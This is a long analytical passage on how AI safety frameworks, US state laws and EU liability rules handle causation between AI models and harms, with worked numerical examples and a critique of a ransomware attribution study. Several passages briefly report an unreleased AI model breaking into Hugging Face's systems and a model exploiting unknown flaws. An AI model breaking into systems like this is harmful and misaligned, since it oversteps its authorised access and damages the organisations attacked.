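OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a but-for test. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it without advanced AI, using tools that existed in, for example, 2021, the year before ChatGPT. A harm also qualifies if it was possible before, but not "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

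Those qualifiers describe the harm in more detail, which makes it easier for AI to count as a cause, just as detail does in the incident databases. Governments made biological weapons long before AI, so such weapons are not net new in themselves, but one made by a student for a few thousand dollars would be.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of 2021 tools. OpenAI must then tighten its security and have safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI does not put a number on "meaningful", so two evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a lead like the one the AI group had in growing cells in the Active Site trial would be enough.

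A model meets the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The threshold applies even if human hackers or a rival's model could do the same.

OpenAI's model Astra was the first to reach that level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might qualify, and a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, while smaller-scale training continued.

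On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. In one test, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it assessed Astra against the 2025 thresholds.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them. The threshold doesn't specify a baseline for comparison.

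Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for new kinds of weapon in May 2026. Its 2025 policy had covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

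The new wording resembles the NESS test. An evaluator considers a team that lacks only one kind of expertise and judges whether the model supplies it. This is easier to check than whether uplift is "substantial", but it could miss a model that helps a little with everything.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research does not use the but-for test. It is met if a model could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double the rate seen without much help from AI and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. In July, Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies when AI is speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down. If progress without AI fell to half its old rate and AI doubled it back to where it was, half of the progress would not have happened without AI. The threshold would still not be met, because the overall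 rate would be unchanged and Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

Google DeepMind's rules are based on "critical capability levels". In the February 2025 version, the level for biological and similar weapons referred to a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The September 2025 version referred instead to uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) described this revision as sharpening its definitions.

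The change matters because expected harm also depends on how many people use the model and what they do with it. If a model raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point for each of 1,000 would-be attackers, no individual becomes much more capable, but the expected number of successful attacks rises by one. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added a further set of "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of the framework, describes this as an improvement but criticises the continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

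Meta's original framework used the most demanding causal language. It based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to catastrophe. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would do so uniquely, which is the same problem as in the example of the two fires. In April 2026 Meta replaced this framework with a broader one, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers loss of control over AI as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

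| Company and version | Causal words | Baseline | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High threshold for biology | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Misuse safeguards before release, and tighter security |
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | "significantly help" | None stated | Protections at least as strong as the present ones |
| Anthropic, July 2026, new weapons | "functionally substitute" for experts | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | The same protections, over a wider range of uses |
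| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift resulting in "additional expected harm" | None in the definition | Security measures, and a review of safeguards before release |
| Meta, original framework | "uniquely enable" | Anything else that could enable the attack | A halt to development if Meta cannot reduce the risk |

### Ten small increments

The case for comparing a model with what already exists comes largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which examines models that anyone can download and modify. Critics had warned about such models explaining how to make a pathogen, which is little evidence of added risk if a search engine gives the same explanation. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to establish the existing risk and defences before estimating the marginal risk of a model, and found that the research of the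 time was mostly insufficient to measure marginal risk.

This advice is sound for a single model. Without it, a government could restrict a useful technology and prevent no harm. But "what already exists" soon includes other AI models, so the baseline rises with every release.

Suppose a motivated beginner has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous project with 2021 tools. Companies then release ten models, each of which raises the chance by one percentage point over the best model before it. A rule requires strong safeguards for any model that adds at least five points.

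| | Chance of success | Added to the best earlier model | Added to 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 2% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Model 5 | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |
| Model 8 | 10% | 1 point | 8 points |
| Model 10 | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

Out of every 1,000 beginners who try, 120 now succeed instead of 20. The rule never requires safeguards if the baseline is the best earlier model, because no model adds more than one percentage point, but it requires them from the fifth model on if the baseline is 2021.

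Removing the models one at a time still leaves most of the harm unattributed. If all ten are available and everyone uses the best one, the tenth, withdrawing it cuts the number of successes from 120 to 110, while withdrawing any other model changes nothing. Single removals therefore account for only 10 of the 100 extra successes, and the other 90 are overdetermined.

Small increments are also nearly impossible to measure. A trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 12%, but fewer than 200 per group to detect a rise from 2% to 12%. If the rate rose by one percentage point with each model, a company could honestly test every model against the one before, find no significant difference ten times in a row, and miss a sixfold increase.

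People who favour marginal risk can reply that it correctly describes a company's choice. A company that withholds the tenth model prevents 10 successes, not 100, and users lose all the model's benefits. The total of 100 is a reason for governments to act on all the models together, but it does not make the tenth model worse.

That reply is partly right, but it treats the other companies' plans as fixed. A release can lead a rival to release its own model sooner, or give the rival outputs to train on. If the seventh model leads to an eighth that nobody would otherwise have built, the seventh has added two points, not one. A marginal analysis that leaves out such reactions will understate the release's marginal effect.

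### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

One solution is to fix the baseline at a particular date, as OpenAI does with 2021, but the result then depends on the year chosen. If two of the ten models already existed in the baseline year, the baseline is 4%, and the five-point rule applies from the seventh model instead of the fifth. Anthropic's 2023 example for new weapons could therefore be more permissive than a 2021 baseline, because a 2023 baseline includes the first generation of widely used chatbots.

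A fixed baseline becomes less informative with time. Once one model crosses the threshold, all its successors do too, so the company needs higher thresholds to distinguish between them. Evaluators also have to recreate baseline conditions that no longer exist, as Active Site did for its internet group, and future participants may have already learned biology from a chatbot.

An absolute limit removes the need to choose a baseline. Suppose a regulator decides that a beginner's chance of success must stay below 10%, whatever the source of the help. Seven models have together added seven percentage points, and an eighth adds one more, which brings the chance to 10%. The eighth model's developer may object that the earlier models added more and stayed on the market. The limit establishes that the total is too high, but somebody still needs other grounds for deciding which company should reduce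 its contribution.

A company can also set an absolute limit on the risk from its own models. By its own account, Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its current policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic has not promised to keep the absolute risk below a fixed level.

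### When a rival releases first

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. A footnote in the 2024 policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

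The 2026 policy sets conditions on this argument. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

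Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But neither promise applies if even one careless competitor has an equally capable model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

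OpenAI has a similar clause. If it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. A rival's release can therefore affect which safeguards OpenAI applies, even though OpenAI measures a model's capabilities against a 2021 baseline.

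Whether relaxing safeguards adds to the overall risk depends on where blocked attackers go next. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse OpenAI's model, whose safeguards stop 95% of them, and that a rival's equally capable model stops 40%. If everyone OpenAI stops then tries the rival, 5 people get help from OpenAI and 57 from the rival, for a total of 62. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 50%, which is still better than the rival, the total rises to 80, because 50 people get help from OpenAI and 30 of the remaining 50 get it from the rival.

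The increase would be even larger if some attackers gave up after the first refusal. It would disappear only if the rival had no effective safeguards and every attacker found its model. OpenAI's first condition should therefore rule out most relaxations if the company applies it strictly. The third condition is much weaker, since any safeguards that stopped more than 40% would satisfy it.

Overdetermination is a problem again when there are several companies, because each can truthfully say that the others' models would be enough for an attacker, so its own adds little. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic alone may be unable to avoid those risks, but the companies together could, as could a government that can regulate all of them.

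### From "materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

State legislators also had to choose wording for the causal link between a model and a harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered mass casualties and other critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a very large AI model. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model responsible, which would have given courts evidence they usually lack.

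A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers far smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework, in which severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

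New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the older phrase "caused or materially enabled". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced its definition with one modelled on California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
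| Causal words | "caused or materially enabled" | "materially contribute" | "caused or materially enabled" | Follows SB 53 |
| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it without a covered model | Excluded if available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" | No separate exclusion | Follows SB 53 |
| Harm through another person | No general rule | No general rule | Counts only under three conditions | Follows SB 53 |
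| Main duty | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Safeguards, and no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework |

"Enable" means to make possible, which suggests a but-for test. If an attacker could have used either of two models, each developer could argue that its model did not enable the attack. "Contribute" is closer to the substantial-factor test, and both developers could have contributed, just as both fires burned the house. But neither California bill defines "materially", so a developer could still argue that a model adding one point in a hundred makes no material contribution.

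California's two bills set different baselines in their exclusions for public information. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing. Information from a smaller AI model could therefore have counted as publicly accessible, and the baseline would have risen as small models improved. SB 53 compares a model with sources other than foundation models, meaning general-purpose AI models of any size, so a developer can't exclude a risk just because other chatbots give the same answer.

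This solves much, but not all, of the rising-baseline problem. AI output can still enter the baseline indirectly, because a website where somebody posts instructions from a chatbot is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion also covers only information. A model might combine scattered facts from 200 papers into one procedure, or diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. That help could be unavailable in a similar form anywhere else, even if every fact involved is public.

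The original RAISE Act had the most explicit rule on harm done by people using AI. It counted a harm inflicted by another person against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's act was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions resemble the courts' limits on liability, but requiring the act to be a "probable" consequence is demanding. If each of a million users has an independent one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack, an attack by any particular user is extremely improbable, yet the chance that at least one user attempts one is about 63%.

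SB 53's list of dangers treats human involvement differently depending on the danger. It includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the usual concern is a human attacker. For cyberattacks, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hacker who directs a model step by step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, while one who gives it a target and leaves it to work may fall inside. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds cover both cases. SB 1047 would have covered a model that only gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

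Courts may seldom have to interpret these phrases, because SB 53 does not make developers liable for a catastrophe itself. The definition mainly determines which risks a large developer must address in its published framework and which incidents it must report to the state. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including when the developer doesn't follow its own framework. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

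Developers therefore choose much of the causal test that the states enforce. SB 53 requires them to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, but it does not specify a level of uplift or a baseline year. They can also revise their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons. The documents they use to comply with the law may differ from their voluntary policies. Anthropic covers SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements alongside its Preparedness Framework.

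## European rules on proving causation

California and New York can fine an AI developer that ignores its own safety framework, but the fine does not compensate the person who was hurt. That person usually has to sue and prove causation. The European Union has made causation easier to prove through a revised Product Liability Directive, but it has abandoned a proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive. Its AI Act also requires companies to report some harms to the authorities before anyone has proved what caused them.

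### What an injured person cannot see

Suppose a man goes to hospital with sudden pain in one leg. An AI triage tool, which ranks patients by urgency, classes him as low risk. Two hours later a doctor sees him, trusts the ranking and diagnoses a pulled muscle without checking the pulse in his foot. In fact a clot is blocking an artery, and the next day surgeons amputate the leg.

The man can show that the ranking was wrong, but not why. The tool may have misread one of his answers, its developer may have trained it on too few patients of his age, or the error may be a rare one that even a good tool would make. The developer holds the logs and the test results, and may have updated the model since. Even with all the records, he would need an expert to interpret them, and the expert might be unable to explain why a large neural network gave him that score.

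When the European Commission proposed liability rules for AI in 2022, it expected judges in such cases to adapt existing rules to reach a fair result. Companies would then find it hard to predict what they might owe, or to insure against it.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the product liability rules from 1985 and, like them, makes manufacturers strictly liable, whether or not they were careless. Article 4 counts software as a product, so the rules cover AI systems. Under Article 6, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm has no claim under these rules.

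A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after its release. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the man cannot win just by showing that next year's version would have ranked him correctly and saved his leg.

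Under Article 10 of the directive, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 helps a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, because the claimant can then have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which matters when the company would otherwise hand over a large volume of logs.

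The rest of Article 10 lets courts presume what the claimant cannot prove.

| What the court presumes | What triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| Defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances |
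| Causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect, the link or both are likely |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these. It might produce tests showing that the tool was as safe as people could expect, or evidence that the clot had already destroyed the leg when the man arrived.

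National courts decide case by case whether proof is excessively difficult. According to DataGuidance, a recital in the directive spares claimants from having to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to qualify. Requiring that explanation would exclude claimants whose difficulty is that they cannot understand the system.

European judges had already made defect and causation easier to prove. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that courts could treat a pacemaker as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the EU's top court let national judges infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling could be especially useful for software, because thousands of hospitals may run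 identical copies of a triage tool, and a high error rate would be evidence about every copy.

### The triage claim under both burdens

Under an ordinary burden of proof, the man first has to prove a defect, and one wrong ranking is not enough to do that. His claim could therefore fail at this step in a country where courts seldom order companies to hand over documents.

If he gets past that, he must prove what would have happened with a correct ranking. Suppose experts estimate a 75% chance that a doctor would then have found the clot in time, and a 60% chance that surgery would then have saved the leg. The probability that a correct ranking would have saved it is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, so he loses even though the tool's error may well have caused the loss of his leg.

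Under the directive, the man's hospital record and an opinion from another doctor should make his claim plausible enough for disclosure. If the company refuses to disclose its evidence, the court presumes a defect. If it discloses, its test results might show that the tool misses blocked arteries in younger patients far more often than a safe tool should, which would prove the defect directly. A late diagnosis is the typical result of ranking urgent patients too low, so the court would also presume that the defect caused the harm. The company would then have to prove that the man would have lost the leg anyway.

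How much that helps him depends on the standard of proof, which the directive leaves to national law. Irish courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, while German courts generally require the judge to be convinced that it is true. Suppose that being convinced means a probability of at least 90%, though judges do not express it as a percentage, and that the same standard applies to a company trying to rebut a presumption.

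| Who must prove what about the 45% | Standard: more than 50% | Standard: about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The man must prove the causal link | He loses | He loses |
| The company must disprove the causal link | He loses, because the company can show 55% | He wins, because the company can show only 55% |

Under the higher standard of proof, shifting the burden changes the result whenever the probability of causation is between 10% and 90%. Shifting it under the lower standard matters mainly when the evidence is too thin for anyone to estimate that probability.

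The presumption for excessive difficulties would probably not help him prove the causal link. He would have to show that the link was "likely", and 45% falls short if "likely" means more than half. In Ireland this presumption may add very little, since showing that a link is more likely than not already proves it.

### When the doctor is also at fault

If the doctor would have missed the clot even with a correct ranking, the defect made no difference, and the company can use that to rebut the causal link. But if both the defect and the doctor's mistake were necessary for the amputation, Article 13 prevents the company from using the mistake to reduce what it owes the man.

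If his losses are €300,000 and a judge considers the hospital 60% to blame, he can still collect the full amount from the company, which can then try to recover the hospital's share under national law. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own 33% of the compensation. The man's own fault could reduce his award, for instance if he had lied to the triage tool about his symptoms.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. It can also argue that the defect arose after the product's release, but not if the cause was a software update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

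### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the hospital's tool went on sale in November 2026, the 1985 rules still apply to it, even if the man loses his leg in 2028. Lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software. But DataGuidance notes that a substantial modification, including one that results from an AI system's continuous learning, counts as a new release. A company that frequently makes major changes to its model could therefore come under the new rules soon.

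All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many looked likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Austria, one of the seven, has since consulted on a draft, but as of 4 December its government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

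A claimant generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. So in a country that misses the deadline, the man would have to persuade a judge to interpret the old national law in line with the new directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

National versions of the directive may also differ where they are supposed to match. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The directive does not expressly let countries vary that threshold, so a court may have to decide whether they can.

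### Reporting a serious incident before proving its cause

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if the AI system's malfunction or other failure "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

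The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the causal phrase, which the OECD also uses, as a but-for test applied to "the harm in its concrete form". The test is met if the harm would probably not have occurred without the AI. As in the incident databases, describing the harm concretely makes it easier for the AI to count as a cause.

The Commission's examples of indirect causation all involve a person or organisation acting on an AI system's output. In one, a system misreads a medical image and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment. In another, which resembles the triage case, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In the others, a lender refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score, and an employer never sees qualified applicants because a recruitment system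 rejected them for their gender or ethnicity.

The draft also excludes incidents due to users' "unexpected errors", which is hard to reconcile with the medical examples. A doctor who relies on a low-risk label is making a predictable error, so the triage case should still qualify. A developer could reply that no competent doctor skips a pulse check because of a computer's ranking.

Providers must report an incident when a causal link is reasonably likely, without waiting to be certain. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.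 This rule could preserve evidence that an injured person needs for a lawsuit years later.

A low causal threshold makes more sense for a report than for a court judgment, because the authorities are looking for patterns and a mistaken report harms the company much less than a mistaken award of damages. A separate reporting duty covers general-purpose models, and the Commission has made clear that a report under it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI filed such a report after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

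Article 73 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application, but until other parts of the Act apply it is hard to see which providers have to report. A week before that date, an amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the delay does not seem to cover it, but the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and therefore which providers have to report.

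Even without the postponement, the triage company might never have to report the amputation under the AI Act. If its tool counts as a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the company would report the injury under medical device law. The postponement also affects the man's lawsuit. A court presumes that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule, but until 2027 or 2028 he cannot rely on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and would have to show that the tool broke some other rule.

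### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered claims based on fault. Companies as well as individuals can bring such claims, against users of AI as well as manufacturers, and for kinds of damage that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. EUbusiness describes the directive's main device as a "presumption of causality". If a victim showed that someone had broken a relevant duty and that a link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely, the court would presume that link.

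This presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. According to comments in a 2024 Council of the EU paper, victims would still have to prove both the fault and the link from the output to the damage, which left the system too complicated for the benefit it offered. In the triage case, the man would still have had to prove what the doctor would have done with a correct ranking. The directive might not have helped him at all because, as the think tank cep pointed out, it excluded claims in which an AI system had only provided information for someone else's decision.

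The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, wanted stronger rules that would reverse the burden of proof, so that a consumer would only have to prove the damage and the involvement of an AI system. Industry associations objected that broad presumptions already came close to a reversal and would encourage weak claims. The think tank cep criticized the withdrawn proposal because defendants would face a very heavy burden in rebutting the presumption, and only they could be forced to disclose evidence. The Product Liability Directive addresses the complaint about disclosure by allowing defendants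 to request evidence from claimants too.

The case for shifting the burden of proof is strongest for questions about the AI system. The developer has the logs and can rerun the model on the same inputs, while the patient has access to neither the logs nor the model. The case is weaker for questions about the doctor, because the developer knows no more than the patient about what the doctor would otherwise have done. Yet once the patient has established a defect, the presumption of a causal link also covers the doctor's part in the chain.

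Both rules produce errors. Suppose 100 patients in a country with the strict standard of proof each have a 45% probability that a correct ranking would have saved their leg. Under the ordinary burden, none of them receives compensation, including the 45 whose legs would have been saved. If the court presumes the link and the company cannot rebut it, all 100 receive compensation, including the 55 who would have lost the leg anyway. The presumption produces more errors in this example, 55 compared with 45, so its supporters need a reason to prefer errors at the company's expense. They can argue that the company sold a defective product and can spread the cost across its customers, whereas an injured patient bears the loss alone.

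The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law, which the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted to also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened before commercial release. The Hugging Face break-in would fall outside the Product Liability Directive because only natural persons can claim for their injuries and losses, and because a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

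## Three estimates of AI's share of a harm

The European rules decide who pays for one injury. Politicians and journalists more often want a single number for a whole kind of harm, such as the share of cyberattacks due to AI. Estimating that number means applying the same counterfactual to thousands of cases. Estimates for ransomware, election deepfakes and suicides among chatbot users show how much the result depends on the method.

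### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In April 2025 two MIT researchers and two employees of the security company Safe Security finished a working paper on it, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminals. In their summary they made the stronger claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

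The 2,272 figure is the total number of attacks in 2024 by eight criminal groups that Siegel and colleagues had labelled as users of AI. It includes all of these groups' attacks that year, whether or not anyone had used AI in them.

The total of 2,811 is also misleading. It equals the number of 2024 attacks by the ten groups listed in another of the paper's tables, so it leaves out attacks by everyone else. That table labels all ten groups "AI-associated", which would make the share 100%.

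| Attacks listed in the paper | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The eight groups counted as AI-enabled | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| The other two groups, Play and Medusa | 489 | 539 |
| All ten | 2,751 | 2,811 |

Some of the evidence for the labels is very thin. For the group Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title described Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is not evidence about 2024. The label for FunkSec is better supported, by a report from the security company Check Point on the group's AI-powered ransomware, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks. The paper also calls WannaCry and NotPetya "AI-powered", but both date from 2017 and spread between computers using ordinary self-copying code.

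Even correct labels would not establish that a group used AI in a particular attack, or that the attack depended on it. To illustrate with invented figures, if the eight groups used AI in 30% of their attacks, and one in ten of those would not have happened without it, AI would be a but-for cause of 68 attacks, or 2.4% of the 2,811.

People who repeated the figure skipped both steps. According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an MIT Sloan School of Management blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks. The blog post's title turned a claim about who the attackers were into one about what they used, and Sivesind's wording turned it into one about what made the attacks possible.

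The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, objected that the paper's labels were wrong and that it offered no evidence for them. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him pointing to the records of companies that respond to attacks, which show criminals getting in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods. MIT Sloan then took the paper off its website and announced that a revised version was being prepared, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

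Beaumont's evidence is a good reason to reject the 80% figure, but it doesn't show that AI's share was zero. A criminal might have used an email written by a chatbot to steal a password. Beaumont's evidence also predates much more capable models, including OpenAI's Astra, so a careful count for 2026 could produce a quite different figure.

In a crude comparison using the paper's own figures, attacks by the eight labelled groups rose by less than 1% between 2023 and 2024, while attacks by the other two rose by 10%. If AI had greatly increased the number of attacks, one might have expected the eight groups' attacks to rise faster. But police disrupted LockBit, the largest of the eight, in early 2024, and its attacks fell from 1,151 to 815. AI could therefore have helped the other seven without visibly affecting the eight groups' total.

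Better data would be hard to get. Mengesha and colleagues estimated trends for chatbots and self-harm, but when they tried the same method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they had to class both as "unclassifiable". Attackers do not disclose which tools they use, and failed attacks go unreported.

### Election deepfakes that were cheap to make without AI

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* did consider what people could have done without AI in the 2024 elections. It used WIRED magazine's worldwide collection of cases. For each one, the reviewers identified what AI was for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. They found that half of the uses were not deceptive, and that the deceptive content was cheap to reproduce by other means. Schneier quotes these findings and agrees with them in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*.

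The best-known American case fits this conclusion. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in a fake Joe Biden voice. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the audio for a political consultant in 20 minutes for $1. A human impressionist could have recorded much the same message, and a consultant willing to organise thousands of calls would probably have hired one.

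However, the cost estimates show what people could have done without AI, while the but-for test depends on what they would have done. Suppose 100 people would each make a fake for $1 with AI, but only 20 would pay $200 to make one without it. A reviewer would find all 100 fakes cheap to reproduce, because $200 is cheap by the standards of a political campaign, even though 80 of them would not exist without AI. The method works best for professionals with budgets and is least reliable for bored amateurs.

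The actual deepfake is still a cause of the deception even if a substitute was available, as with the noon order in the hospital example. But the substitute matters for policy, because the deception might continue even if a government removed the AI tool.

The cost of a fake also doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind or vote. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories before the US election, about immigrants eating pets and the federal response to two hurricanes. This supports the review's advice to concentrate on why people want misinformation. But another researcher PolitiFact interviewed thought deepfakes had been rather effective at stirring up hostility between the parties, and a count of false stories cannot rule that out.

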